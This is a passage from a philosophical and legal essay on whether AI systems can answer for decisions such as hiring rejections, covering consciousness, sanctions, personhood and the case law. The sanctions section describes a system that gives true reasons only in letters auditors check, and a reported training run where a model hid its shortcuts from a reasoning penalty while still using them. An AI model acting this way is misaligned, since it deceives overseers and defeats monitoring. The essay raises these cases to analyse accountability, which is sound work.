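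They think the real problem is a *control gap*, in which an agent's control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. The agent's makers can close the gap by turning it into a moral agent, but it can also be closed by giving people meaningful control, adding safety barriers, or restricting where the agent operates. For a company, meaningful control might mean arranging roles so that a warning reaches the person who can act on it. For the hiring system, it might mean that a manager has to approve any new criterion. That could make the system safe enough to use, but it would not give the criterion a human author if the manager approved it the way the first firm's recruiter approved the ranking.

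Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, goes further and argues that AI's responsibility gap is an old problem in a new setting. If AI systems are moral agents that can be responsible, he thinks we have to understand them through the idea of a responsible collective agent. If they are moral agents without responsibility, or not moral agents at all, the gap reduces to the *problem of many hands*, Dennis Thompson's name for the way responsibility in a complex organisation spreads across so many people that, as AIhub puts it, "no individual seems accountable". Llorca Albareda still sees some issues as specific to AI, such as responsibility for huge databases and for the criteria used in training, and the large number of systems.

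Many hands describes the first firm well, but it fits the second firm's hiring system less well. Many people helped build that system, and we could divide the blame for a bad result among them. But if the system worked out its criterion for itself, their combined contributions would not include anyone's reason for thinking that a good colleague is one who helps others. If the system cannot have reasons either, the criterion has no author.

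### A committee without people

Suppose three people form a hiring committee. They vote on each requirement, publish their reasons and hear appeals. The firm then replaces them one by one with AI systems. After the last person has gone, the rules, records and appeals are unchanged. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) workshop included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a mixed group, like this committee when it has both people and AI systems, can be blameworthy.

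The committee is still answerable if its procedure was what made it so. But if it was answerable because its people understood the complaints, it stopped being answerable as they were replaced, unless the replacements understand complaints too. We cannot tell from existing institutions which account is right, because they have always had both procedures and people.

If companies and courts are responsible in their own right, then an answerable party need not be a human being or have a single mind, and it can survive the replacement of all its members. An applicant could not then dismiss the committee's reply merely because no person wrote it, or because the vendor had since changed the models. He could still doubt that any of the committee's three systems had understood his objection, and the firm would have to examine the systems themselves to settle that.

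## Whether an answerable author must be able to feel

Suppose the firm examines the committee's three systems and finds that they treat objections as a careful person would. A critic could accept this finding and still say that the systems cannot answer to an applicant, because none of them feels anything.

"Feeling" here means *phenomenal consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. *Sentience* is usually narrower, meaning the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Philosophers have given at least four reasons for thinking that a responsible party must be able to feel, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

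### Resentment and remorse

As Shoemaker (2017) explains in *Response-Dependent Responsibility; or, A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Blame*, P. F. Strawson held that people care a great deal about others' attitudes towards them, so they demand some goodwill and resent those who withhold it. On his view, being responsible consists in being open to such responses, and there is no earlier fact about responsibility for us to detect. This reverses the common assumption that we resent a wrongdoer because she is already responsible for what she did.

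Fischer and Ravizza objected that a society could be mistaken about who is responsible, for example if it never held women responsible or if it blamed people with profound intellectual disabilities. Shoemaker answers by comparing responsibility with humour. His examples of funny things include a friend's impression of Christopher Walken, Laurel and Hardy failing to get a piano up a flight of stairs, and a ketchup bottle that makes a rude noise. He thinks they have nothing in common except that amusement is a fitting response to them. A comedian isn't funny just because crowds laugh at him, since the crowds may be wrong. Likewise, someone is responsible if she *merits* resentment, whatever her society feels.

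A critic of machine responsibility can build on this account as follows:

1. To be responsible is to be a fitting target of resentment and similar attitudes.
2. Resentment fits only those who have shown others ill will or too little regard.
3. Something that feels nothing has no will towards others, good or ill.
4. So something that feels nothing is not responsible.

The third premise goes beyond Strawson's account, in which the feelings that define responsibility belong to the people who respond. Something can merit a feeling without having feelings itself, as a joke can merit amusement. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, accepts the premise and says of algorithms that "they do not feel ill will or contempt". But she also quotes the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who defines good will as responsiveness to moral reasons and a lack of good will as indifference to them. By that definition, a hiring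 system would show too little regard for people who had been ill if it understood that its criterion was unfair to them and kept it to save effort. The argument therefore depends on whether a system could understand that unfairness without feeling.

Strawson also exempts people who are incapacitated for ordinary relationships, and a critic could say that anything unable to love or be hurt is in that position. But a dispute over a job application requires much less of a relationship than a friendship does.

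Robert Sparrow asks more of the responsible party itself. Sparrow and Flenady restate an argument that he has developed in papers going back to 2004:

1. Something can be responsible only if it could conceivably feel remorse and suffer punishment.
2. Talk of remorse or suffering makes sense only where people can tell the real thing from a pretence.
3. People do this by means of expressive faces, voices and bodies, which machines lack.
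4. So machines cannot be responsible.

Sparrow and Flenady add that we must be able to imagine feeling remorse for having blamed the thing unjustly. They follow Wittgenstein in treating these as claims about how the concepts work. We judge whether a wrongdoer is remorseful or only irritated by the consequences by watching her face and listening to her tone of voice. If something looked like a filing cabinet, nothing would count as judging its remorse correctly or incorrectly. It would be equally unclear whether anyone had punished it, because punishment, unlike rehabilitation, is linked to suffering.

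People also rely on evidence of remorse other than facial expression. Suppose a recruiter writes to apologise to an applicant who was rejected by letter and has never seen her face. He can judge her sincerity by whether she admits things he could not have discovered, and by whether she repeats the wrong when it would suit her. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that this works only because he knows a human wrote the apology. A robot with a very expressive face would then be a hard case for them, because they say no amount of behaviour could show that a machine really feels something, and a facial expression is behaviour too. If such a face were enough, engineers could remove the obstacle. If it were not, the argument would have to rest on something other than expression. Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that their view is controversial and conflicts with a long tradition of treating minds as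 only contingently connected to bodies.

### Whether understanding requires experience

Véliz starts from the *zombies* of philosophy of mind, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but experience nothing. She asks whether they could be moral agents. A moral zombie gives to charity and betrays its friends just as people do, but it takes no joy in saving a life and feels no guilt after ending one. She thinks that algorithms resemble such creatures in some of what they do, and argues:

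1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons, so it must understand them.
2. Nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone without some experience of pain and pleasure.
3. AI systems have no such experience.
4. So AI systems are not moral agents.

Véliz does not require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But if you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and it moves, Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason, because it has never felt pain. For something like a zombie, she says, values could only be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

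She also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that a killer robot could not become a pacifist. The claim about persuasion is now hard to defend, since users argue language models into changing their answers every day, but her main argument does not depend on it.

The most detailed reply is Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). Semler, whose doctorate Véliz co-supervised, accepts that a moral agent needs *access consciousness*, which means that information is available to its memory, reasoning and other systems. She denies that it needs experience. The philosopher Neil Levy had already defended a similar claim about moral responsibility, which Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disputes on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds. Semler goes through four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that an unfeeling agent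 could have each of them:

1. It could act intentionally, because beliefs, desires and intentions need not be felt. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport to Zurich because of it, without any accompanying sensation.
2. It could have moral concepts. When other people are hurt, we use a third-person concept of pain. An agent that had never felt pain could still know that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad.
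3. It could respond to moral reasons. If the quick way home would injure a bystander, the agent could notice this, count it against that route and take the longer one.
4. It could understand morality. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, on which someone understands why an act is wrong if she can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

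In her thesis, Semler also rejects the argument that an agent with all four capacities might still be unable to use them without feeling, because nothing would move it to act well or guide it when it did. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. Semler replies that a desire can supply the motive without being felt, since many philosophers define desire by its role in producing action. She adds that people sometimes do the right thing regardless of how it will make them feel. Feelings guide people but also mislead them, as when fear or frustration distorts a soldier's judgment.

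The hardest part of Semler's case is about moral understanding, which she points out regularly goes beyond experience. People who have never been refugees can see why it matters that someone is one, and we can see why hurting an octopus is wrong even though nobody knows what it is like to be one. But everyone in these examples has felt something, and Véliz can reply that this small amount of experience makes the rest of their understanding possible. Semler admits that her claim about agents with no experience at all is partly speculative, but she thinks her opponents must explain why understanding morality in general should require a little acquaintance with pain.

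An answerable author might need to be able to feel because experience teaches us that pain is *bad*, and not only that people avoid it. An agent without experience would have to take this on trust, like a wine merchant with no sense of taste who relies on other people's ratings. He might stock excellent wine, but if a customer disputed a rating, he could only refer her to the critic who gave it. This would matter for answerability because an answerable party has to defend its judgment itself.

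Many of the reasons disputed in hiring do not seem to require feeling to understand. To see why it is unfair to mark people down for having been ill, one has to grasp that the illness was not their fault and is weak evidence about their work. Semler notes that abstract concepts such as equality do not obviously involve any feeling. A system that cannot feel would have more trouble judging how much a contemptuous letter hurts. Véliz would reject this distinction because she says that entities that do not feel cannot value anything, including fairness. But her examples concern bodily pain and distress, so they give less support to that broader claim.

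### Vulnerability to other people

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) think the debate about responsibility gaps has focused on the wrong problem. They call the usual worry about knowledge and control a "red herring" because people often fall short on both. Hidden biases, hunger and tiredness affect people's choices without their noticing. They acknowledge that some of the experiments behind these claims may not replicate, but think enough of the evidence survives to undermine the traditional picture.

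Yet we go on holding one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant think the practice is justified because it helps people to *become* more responsible. They compare responsibility to mountain biking, a skill that people have to keep up, and contrast it with a stable trait such as lactose intolerance. Other people's anger and disappointment are part of the training. Their objection to machine responsibility follows from this:

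1. Holding a party responsible is justified if it helps to make that party a more responsible agent.
2. It has this effect only on a party that is vulnerable to other people's responses, for example through shame or exclusion.
3. Machines are not vulnerable in this way.
4. So holding machines responsible is not justified.

In one of Vallor and Vierkant's examples, a doctor misses a diagnosis and the patient is left permanently disabled. She may never find out why she missed it, but the patient knows who has to face him, and his sense of betrayal may lead her to check her next guess with a colleague. If he had instead uploaded his test results to an automated service, the people behind it would be engineers, data scientists and a medical evaluator who samples the results, none of whom he has met. Vallor and Vierkant think the bigger problem is that the organisation keeps these people, who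 are capable of shame, out of the patient's reach. They also describe an airline desk agent who can only repeat what an automated system has decided. A stranded passenger can hurt her feelings, but his anger cannot improve anything, because she had almost nothing to do with the decision.

Vallor and Vierkant reject Gogoshin's proposal that a machine could join the moral community by reliably following moral norms, because holding others responsible is meant to produce better agents as well as better behaviour. Citing Per Milam, they point out that we could steer an asteroid away from Earth without making it responsible. But the second firm's hiring system differs from an asteroid in that it changes its criterion after an applicant gives it an argument. Vallor and Vierkant would say that the system does not understand the reasons behind the complaint. If so, its lack of understanding excludes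 it from responsibility, whether or not it is also invulnerable, and the dispute returns to Véliz's question.

Another argument that vulnerability matters is that people build trust and learn who they are when they call one another to account. This is a good reason to keep people in these exchanges, but it does not show that a machine could not answer for a decision.

### A psychopath and an unfeeling official

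Some philosophers conclude that feeling matters for accountability but not for answerability, as Kropf does in the case of care robots. The distinction makes sense because someone who demands reasons wants a defence or a disavowal, whereas someone who blames often wants the wrongdoer to feel bad. So Sparrow's argument about remorse and punishment could succeed without applying to answerability. Shoemaker, too, claims only that his account fits at least one domain of responsibility.

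Even accountability may require less feeling than it seems to. Semler discusses an argument by Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess that a company can have the functional parts of guilt. It can accept that it was at fault, examine its failures, compensate the victims and change the habits that led to the harm. Semler agrees that this is useful, but thinks that after a harm such as an oil spill, people also want somebody to feel terrible about it, which the company itself cannot do.

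Vallor and Vierkant resist separating answerability from feeling. They tie answerability to attitudes such as resentment, because they think a demand for an answer should be able to move the party who receives it. But they also say that if a passing driver hits a car you borrowed from a friend, you have to explain what happened and help your friend report it. You did nothing wrong, so answering does not always involve feeling guilty.

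We can test the distinction on two people. Psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain, but they show little remorse or sympathy. A psychopathic recruiter might turn down applicants who look after sick relatives because he considers such applicants a nuisance. An applicant can sensibly ask him why. He knows his reason and knows that others will call it unfair, and he can defend it or disavow it, which is all Hubbs requires. But there is little point in complaining to him, because the unfairness gives him no reason to change anything.

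Véliz thinks that psychopaths are not full moral agents because they can report what others consider wrong but have no moral convictions of their own. Semler suggests that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that defects in their self-control and reasoning explain the problem. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once. Véliz also cites a study in which psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain tended to be more callous. This suggests a link between feeling and concern for others but does not show that concern requires feeling.

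Suppose an official who fills public jobs has lost all her feelings through illness, including pain, guilt and sympathy. She still reads every file twice and looks for evidence against her first opinion. When an applicant shows that she has misread a rule, she admits it, reopens his case and checks whether she made the same mistake in others. He would do much better to complain to her than to the psychopath, even though the psychopath has feelings. She seems answerable for her decisions. But if an applicant had missed out on a job because she was careless, he might find her apology incomplete, because she could sincerely admit that she had been wrong but could not *feel* sorry.

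Véliz can reply that the official remembers pain and therefore still understands what a rejection does to people. If the official had never felt anything, she would be a moral zombie, and our intuitions about a creature nobody has met are hard to trust. The example supports the claim that someone can answer for a decision without feeling anything at the time, but it doesn't show whether she could have learned to do so without ever having felt anything.

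### What the science of consciousness could settle

As of 2026, no accepted test can establish whether an AI system is conscious. If *computational functionalism* is true, carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, and a future machine could be conscious whatever it was made of. Critics such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block suspect that consciousness depends on biology, in which case better software might never produce it. A language model's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence either way, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them.

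If researchers showed that the hiring system felt pleasure and pain, Véliz's argument would no longer exclude it, although she considers sentience necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. Experiences that were neither pleasant nor painful would not be enough for her. Sparrow and Flenady would probably question what the finding meant, since a system in a data centre would still have no face. Vallor and Vierkant would want to know whether other people's anger in particular could hurt it, and its capacity for pain would not help an applicant reach the people behind it. The argument from resentment would depend on whether the system cared how it treated others, and it could feel pain without caring about anyone.

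Showing that the system feels nothing would confirm Véliz's premise about AI systems but would not settle her disagreement with Semler. Semler already assumes that the machine feels nothing and argues that it could still be a moral agent.

### Jobs that an unfeeling agent should not have

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) argues that there is sometimes reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker to an unconscious one. In her thesis, she compares two cases, assuming equal competence in both. A mechanic must decide whether to move a customer up the queue because the customer's cat is sick. A military commander must decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks an unfeeling moral agent would be acceptable as the mechanic but not as the commander. A military unit depends on a shared sense of being in it together, and we expect a commander to feel the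 weight of such a decision.

Semler prefers a human being when a role involves a relationship that needs shared feeling, or when people reasonably want the decision-maker to be capable of guilt. An unfeeling doctor might be acceptable for a single screening but not for years of treatment. She would keep unfeeling agents off juries, partly because jurors are meant to be the defendant's peers, and an unfeeling agent could never be in the defendant's position, as a human juror one day could.

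She lists hiring managers among the harder cases but does not decide about them, and her tests give a mixed result. Many applicants meet a recruiter once or not at all, which makes the recruiter more like the mechanic. An unfair rejection usually calls for a new decision or compensation, and nobody has to feel guilty to provide either. A manager who will work beside the person she hires is different, because she is also choosing a relationship. The point about peers also has some force, since a recruiter has looked for work and may have to do so again under rules like the ones she applies, while the hiring system never will. But we already accept many decision-makers who fail this test, such as an asylum judge who will almost certainly never seek asylum.

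Someone unfit for a role can still be the author of a decision made in it. A judge who hears her own cousin's case should have stepped aside, but the verdict is still hers and she has to answer for it. If Semler is right, an unfeeling system could likewise be the author of a hiring decision that the firm should have left to a person. Semler objects more strongly to using today's systems, which she does not consider moral agents. In her view, leaving a moral decision to one of them replaces an action with mere behaviour, which is wrong even if the results are reliable.

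Semler's view about roles also relies on the assumption that nobody can wrong an unfeeling agent. She accepts that people could destroy such an agent, or even punish it for something it had not done, without wronging it. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues instead that autonomy can give something moral standing even if it has no welfare. If he is right, a system that can author its decisions might be a moral patient for that reason alone.

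## To whom a system could answer, and what the law says

A rejected applicant at the second firm can appeal only to the hiring system that rejected him. The system may reply honestly and even change its criterion, but if it dismisses a good objection, nobody outside it has to hear the case. The applicant needs a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can overrule the system.

Kun illustrates this relation with Clause 61 of Magna Carta, which in 1215 provided for twenty-five elected barons to watch over the king of England. Any four of them could bring him a complaint and claim redress, and if he refused, the twenty-five could use force, even if he thought he had done nothing wrong. Kun thinks that people affected by AI now have weak or no means of questioning something powerful, as the barons did before 1215.

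He describes accountability as a *Markov chain*, a set of stages with some probability of moving from each to the next. Somebody delegates a task to an AI system, and a forum asks for an explanation, gets a response, discusses it, reaches a judgment and imposes a sanction. Finally, somebody updates the system. A chain like this is only as good as its links. Suppose that the response, discussion, judgment and sanction each followed from the stage before in four cases out of five. Only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of justified complaints would then end in a sanction. (The numbers are invented.)

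Supplying information requires the least of a machine. A flight recorder does it without being held answerable for the crash. It is often harder to find out who holds the information. Brännström and colleagues point out that people have different legitimate questions. An applicant wants to know why he was turned down, while an auditor wants to know whether everyone was treated equally. The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it, so neither may be able to answer both questions alone.

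Discussion requires more, and it is the stage people most often leave out. Kun compares his chain with seven stages of AI auditing identified by researchers who reviewed 435 audit tools, and none of the seven explicitly covers debate. An auditor can examine a ranking tool thoroughly without discussing anything with it. To take part in a discussion, the hiring system would have to respond to objections it had not anticipated and comply with a ruling it thought mistaken. The forum would also need some protection, because a system that had read every application could overwhelm a small tribunal with plausible detail.

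Kun's definition, however, does not require the machine to do any of this, because the forum can question a responsible party, such as the developer, about the AI. An AI system could therefore be "accountable" in his sense because its makers answer for it.

### Whether people want machines to justify themselves

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked Americans about a court that used both human judges and an AI program in bail cases. The cases involved real defendants in Florida. Each respondent read eight of them, four with a human and four with the program, and rated statements about responsibility on a seven-point scale. The human or program advised a judge in one experiment (200 valid respondents) and made the decision in the other (194).

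In both experiments, respondents agreed more strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself than with any other statement about responsibility. They expected slightly more justification from human advisers than from AI advisers, a difference of 0.167 points, but the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI decision-makers. Respondents did see humans as having more of the skill, authority and duty that the job involved. Blame and a duty to compensate got the least support, at similar levels for humans and machines.

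The respondents were younger and much more liberal than the American population, and the experiments took place before most people had talked with a chatbot. Their agreement that a program "should justify" its decision is also ambiguous. They might have wanted the program to defend a judgment, or its makers to build something that prints its reasons. Lima and colleagues adopt the second interpretation and recommend explainable AI. The results are good evidence that people will not accept an unexplained decision just because a machine made it, but weaker evidence that people regard the machine as the party that owes the explanation.

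### What a sanction could achieve

People may punish because they think a wrongdoer deserves it, or to deter others, compensate a victim or make the wrongdoer a better judge of reasons. Whether a machine could deserve punishment depends largely on whether punishment requires suffering. The other purposes are easier to apply to the hiring system.

Deterrence works on anything that can foresee a sanction and has an aim the sanction would frustrate. Suppose the system could save an hour by sending a stock reason instead of the true one. If auditors check one letter in fifty and suspend the system for a hundred hours for each false reason they find, the expected loss is two hours. A system that aims to fill its posts quickly should then tell the truth, whether or not it dreads suspension. But it could also avoid suspension by learning which letters auditors check and giving true reasons only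 in those. A penalty on written reasoning had a similar effect in the training run described in Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon. The model mentioned its shortcuts less often but kept using them.

Repair is partly about money, and Lima and colleagues observe that current AI systems have no assets to compensate anyone with. If the firm gave its system a budget for fines, the money would still be the firm's. The applicant may not mind whose money it is, and may prefer a fair hearing to a payment. The hiring system can give him such a hearing by reopening his case.

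Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit defend the last purpose in *The Hard Problem of Responsibility* (2015), arguing that people's sensitivity to reasons depends partly on knowing that others will call on them to live up to it. A friend who says "You could have done better" is encouraging the ability to do better as well as saying that it exists. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) quotes McGeer's condition for being responsible, which is to be susceptible to "the scaffolding power of the reactive attitudes", experienced as moral address. The hiring system shows something like this susceptibility when an objection leads it to examine its criterion more carefully next time. But the word "experienced" may exclude the system if an agent has to feel the force of a reproach as well as understand it.

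Retraining is the most obvious sanction for a machine, but it resembles medical treatment more than punishment because it does not persuade the system of anything. Its effect on the system's sensitivity to reasons would depend on the method. Rewarding the system for distinguishing good objections from bad ones might improve its judgment, while penalising it for every complaint would teach it to placate people. It is also unclear whether the retrained system would still be the one that made the decision.

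Taking away some of the system's authority looks more promising. A tribunal could order that a person sign every rejection for three months, much as a medical regulator can restrict a doctor's practice. This would protect applicants immediately. The system could still explain its decisions, correct old cases and earn its authority back, so the sanction could influence it through its reasoning. The restriction would cost the firm money and tempt it to lift the restriction early, so the tribunal should not belong to the firm.

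Shutting down an AI system protects people more completely, as long as every copy is shut down, since the vendor could otherwise start another in minutes. But a system that no longer runs cannot improve or put anything right. We take a faulty lift out of service to protect people, whether or not the lift was to blame, and shutting down an AI system makes sense for the same reason.

The public seems to want to punish machines while expecting the punishment to achieve little. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues report two studies with 3,559 participants. Participants wanted to punish automated agents to which they attributed no mental states. They doubted that punishment would deter anyone or satisfy the wish for retribution, and they were unwilling to let the agents own assets from which a fine could be paid.

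### Personhood in separate pieces

A court can fine a company because the law treats the company as a person that owns things. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, suggest doing something similar for AI agents without first deciding what the agents are. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that communities confer to solve practical problems. They model this on Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that the rights of ownership can be held separately, so that someone may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. Likewise, a society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without assuming that it is conscious.

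Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a comparable problem. Ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owners do not come forward to settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues propose that a court could similarly seize an agent's working capital or "arrest" its software. For that, the agent would have to be *addressable*, which means others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. A public register or a cryptographic identity might give others a way to identify and reach it.

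Leibo and colleagues contrast the ship with the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The ship's status exists so that people can make claims against it, while the river's rests on the duties that local Māori owe to it as an ancestor. They imagine a community that one day feels such duties towards an AI that has taught its children for generations.

Critics object that personhood would let makers shift their liability onto a machine. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this argument in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), when the European Parliament was considering a legal status for advanced robots. A vendor could, for example, register its hiring system as a person, give it a few thousand pounds and direct every rejected applicant to sue it. Companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries this way, but unlike the hiring system, a subsidiary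 has directors.

The arrest of ships suggests a partial answer. A ship is valuable and its owners usually want it back, so seizing it pressures them. A legislature could imitate this by requiring AI persons to hold capital or insurance and keeping their makers liable. It could also reserve legal personhood for agents with no traceable owner, where there is no one who would escape liability. These rules would meet most of the objection, but the money and the pressure would still have to come from people.

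Personhood of this kind would let the applicant sue the system but would not give them reasons for the decision, just as a ship can be arrested after a collision but nobody asks it to justify what happened. Leibo and colleagues would not see this as a failure, because they think the useful question is which duties to assign, and they decline to list criteria that an AI must meet. But an agent needs certain capacities to fulfill some duties. A court can take money from an agent that understands nothing, but a duty to give reasons would be pointless if the agent had none.

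### Whether a decision needs a mental process

Australian judges have had to decide whether a letter can be a decision if nobody thought it through. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid that amount in full. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

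In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest because he thought he lacked the authority to cancel so large a sum. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

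Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown any letter by saying it did not reflect what its officer was thinking. He noted that a court's order is a decision even when it fails to express what the judge intended.

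The majority's view still stands. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that in October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success. *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible meaning of "decision".

Like Walton's account of authorship, the majority's test looks behind the document for an act of judgment. The case also shows a danger in using such a test to decide what is legally binding. Nobody had authored the cancellation, and the man who had relied on it bore the cost. It seems better to hold the tax office to its letter, as Kerr would have done, and to treat the lack of an author as a fault the office must answer for. Neither opinion settles whether a machine could carry out the mental process. The template plainly did not, and Kerr was concerned with what binds an agency, not whether its software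 can justify anything.

A legislature can avoid the problem by giving a computer's output the force of a decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises that a system needs express authority to make administrative decisions under Australian legislation. New Zealand extended such authority in its welfare system in May 2026, but the government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) says this covers only straightforward decisions that require no discretion.

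Australia's government went much further in a 2026 bill on disability support. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that people's most basic rights were at stake and that automated decisions would be harder to review. Parliament has since passed the bill, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*. A statute like this can give a computer's output the legal effect of a judgment, but it can't turn that output into an actual judgment.

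Since November 2025, a mandatory tool in Australia's aged-care system has set people's level of funding from data that human assessors collect, and neither the assessors nor anyone else can overrule the result. Some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were placed in a lower category. iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review. In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to let people override automated decisions across the federal government, but *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) describes the government as unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards. A more modest duty applies from 10 December 2026, when organisations under Australia's Privacy Act must disclose their use of automated decision-making, as MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making*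 (2026) explains.

### The right to a human being

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

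In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a firm to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person approve whatever the machine recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, which argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks decided who got a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would be unable to explain the score, and the company that could explain it would not have to. The first firm's recruiter and her vendor could easily be in the same position. In a 2025 ruling about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

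Under the SCHUFA ruling, the company that runs the scoring makes the decision, not its software. Article 22 remains in force, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The safeguards are also based on the assumption that the remedy for a bad machine decision is human intervention. A job applicant could insist on it even if the hiring system had already given him a better answer than any recruiter could.

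Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, defends that preference for decisions by public officials. His main example is a plan by Nevada's unemployment agency to have a Google AI service draft rulings on contested benefit claims. The service would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a result for a human referee to review and sign. The agency hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee working that quickly might approve a mistaken finding of fact, and a court hearing an appeal generally cannot replace the referee's judgment with its own.

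Pasquale would object even if the drafts were accurate. He relies on the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider submissions about a site sacred to Aboriginal women but read only a summary. The judges held that he had to apply his own mind to what the submissions said. Pasquale concludes that an official cannot fulfil such a duty by adopting machine-written reasons. He allows exceptions for simple cases, such as fining a driver caught on camera running a red light, and he does not expect ministers to read every page of a 700-page file.

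He also argues that a language model only predicts the next word and therefore cannot engage with a case as a human clerk can. The experiment with the Othello model suggests that this argument is weaker than his point about *Tickner*, which doesn't depend on how the machine works. The minister would have failed in his duty even if a brilliant human lawyer had written the summary, because Parliament had given the decision to him. So officials may not quietly hand their judgment to a machine. It is a separate question whether Parliament could openly give the decision to a machine able to consider submissions.

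### Authorship in copyright and science

American copyright law reserves authorship for people. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. The judges reasoned that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human, because it bases the length of copyright on the author's lifespan, provides for the author's surviving spouse and children, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in March 2026, so the ruling stands. People can still register work they made with the help of AI.

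In this ruling, the judges decided who can own rights in a work and said little about who could answer for one. A machine could make every choice in the picture and still fail the test because it has no lifespan or heirs. The judges left Congress to decide whether to change the law.

Scientific journals exclude AI from authorship for a reason much closer to answerability. After ChatGPT appeared as a co-author on several papers, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, stated in 2023 that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has a similar rule, and requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of a paper, including helping to investigate doubts about its accuracy.

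An AI system can do some of what an author does after publication. The research agents that withdrew their own headline result did so promptly, which human authors often fail to do. But when an editor suspects fraud, she can write to the author's university, which can investigate and dismiss the author. No institution has that role for a research agent. The journals' rule therefore rests partly on the limits of today's systems and partly on the lack of a body to which they could answer. Such a body could be created without any improvement in the systems.

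### Who has to answer now

Some American states have ruled out the kind of status that Leibo and colleagues propose. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Both laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, such as rivers.

Other laws prevent people from blaming the machine. In February 2026, New South Wales passed a law requiring businesses to protect workers from risks created by algorithms, including excessive workloads and unlawful discrimination. McDonald (2026), in *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems*, quotes the responsible minister as saying that if a business delegates tasks to a harmful algorithm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". The law also creates something like Kun's forum, because holders of workplace entry permits, who are usually union officials, can give 48 hours' notice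 and demand help inspecting the system. In California, a law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

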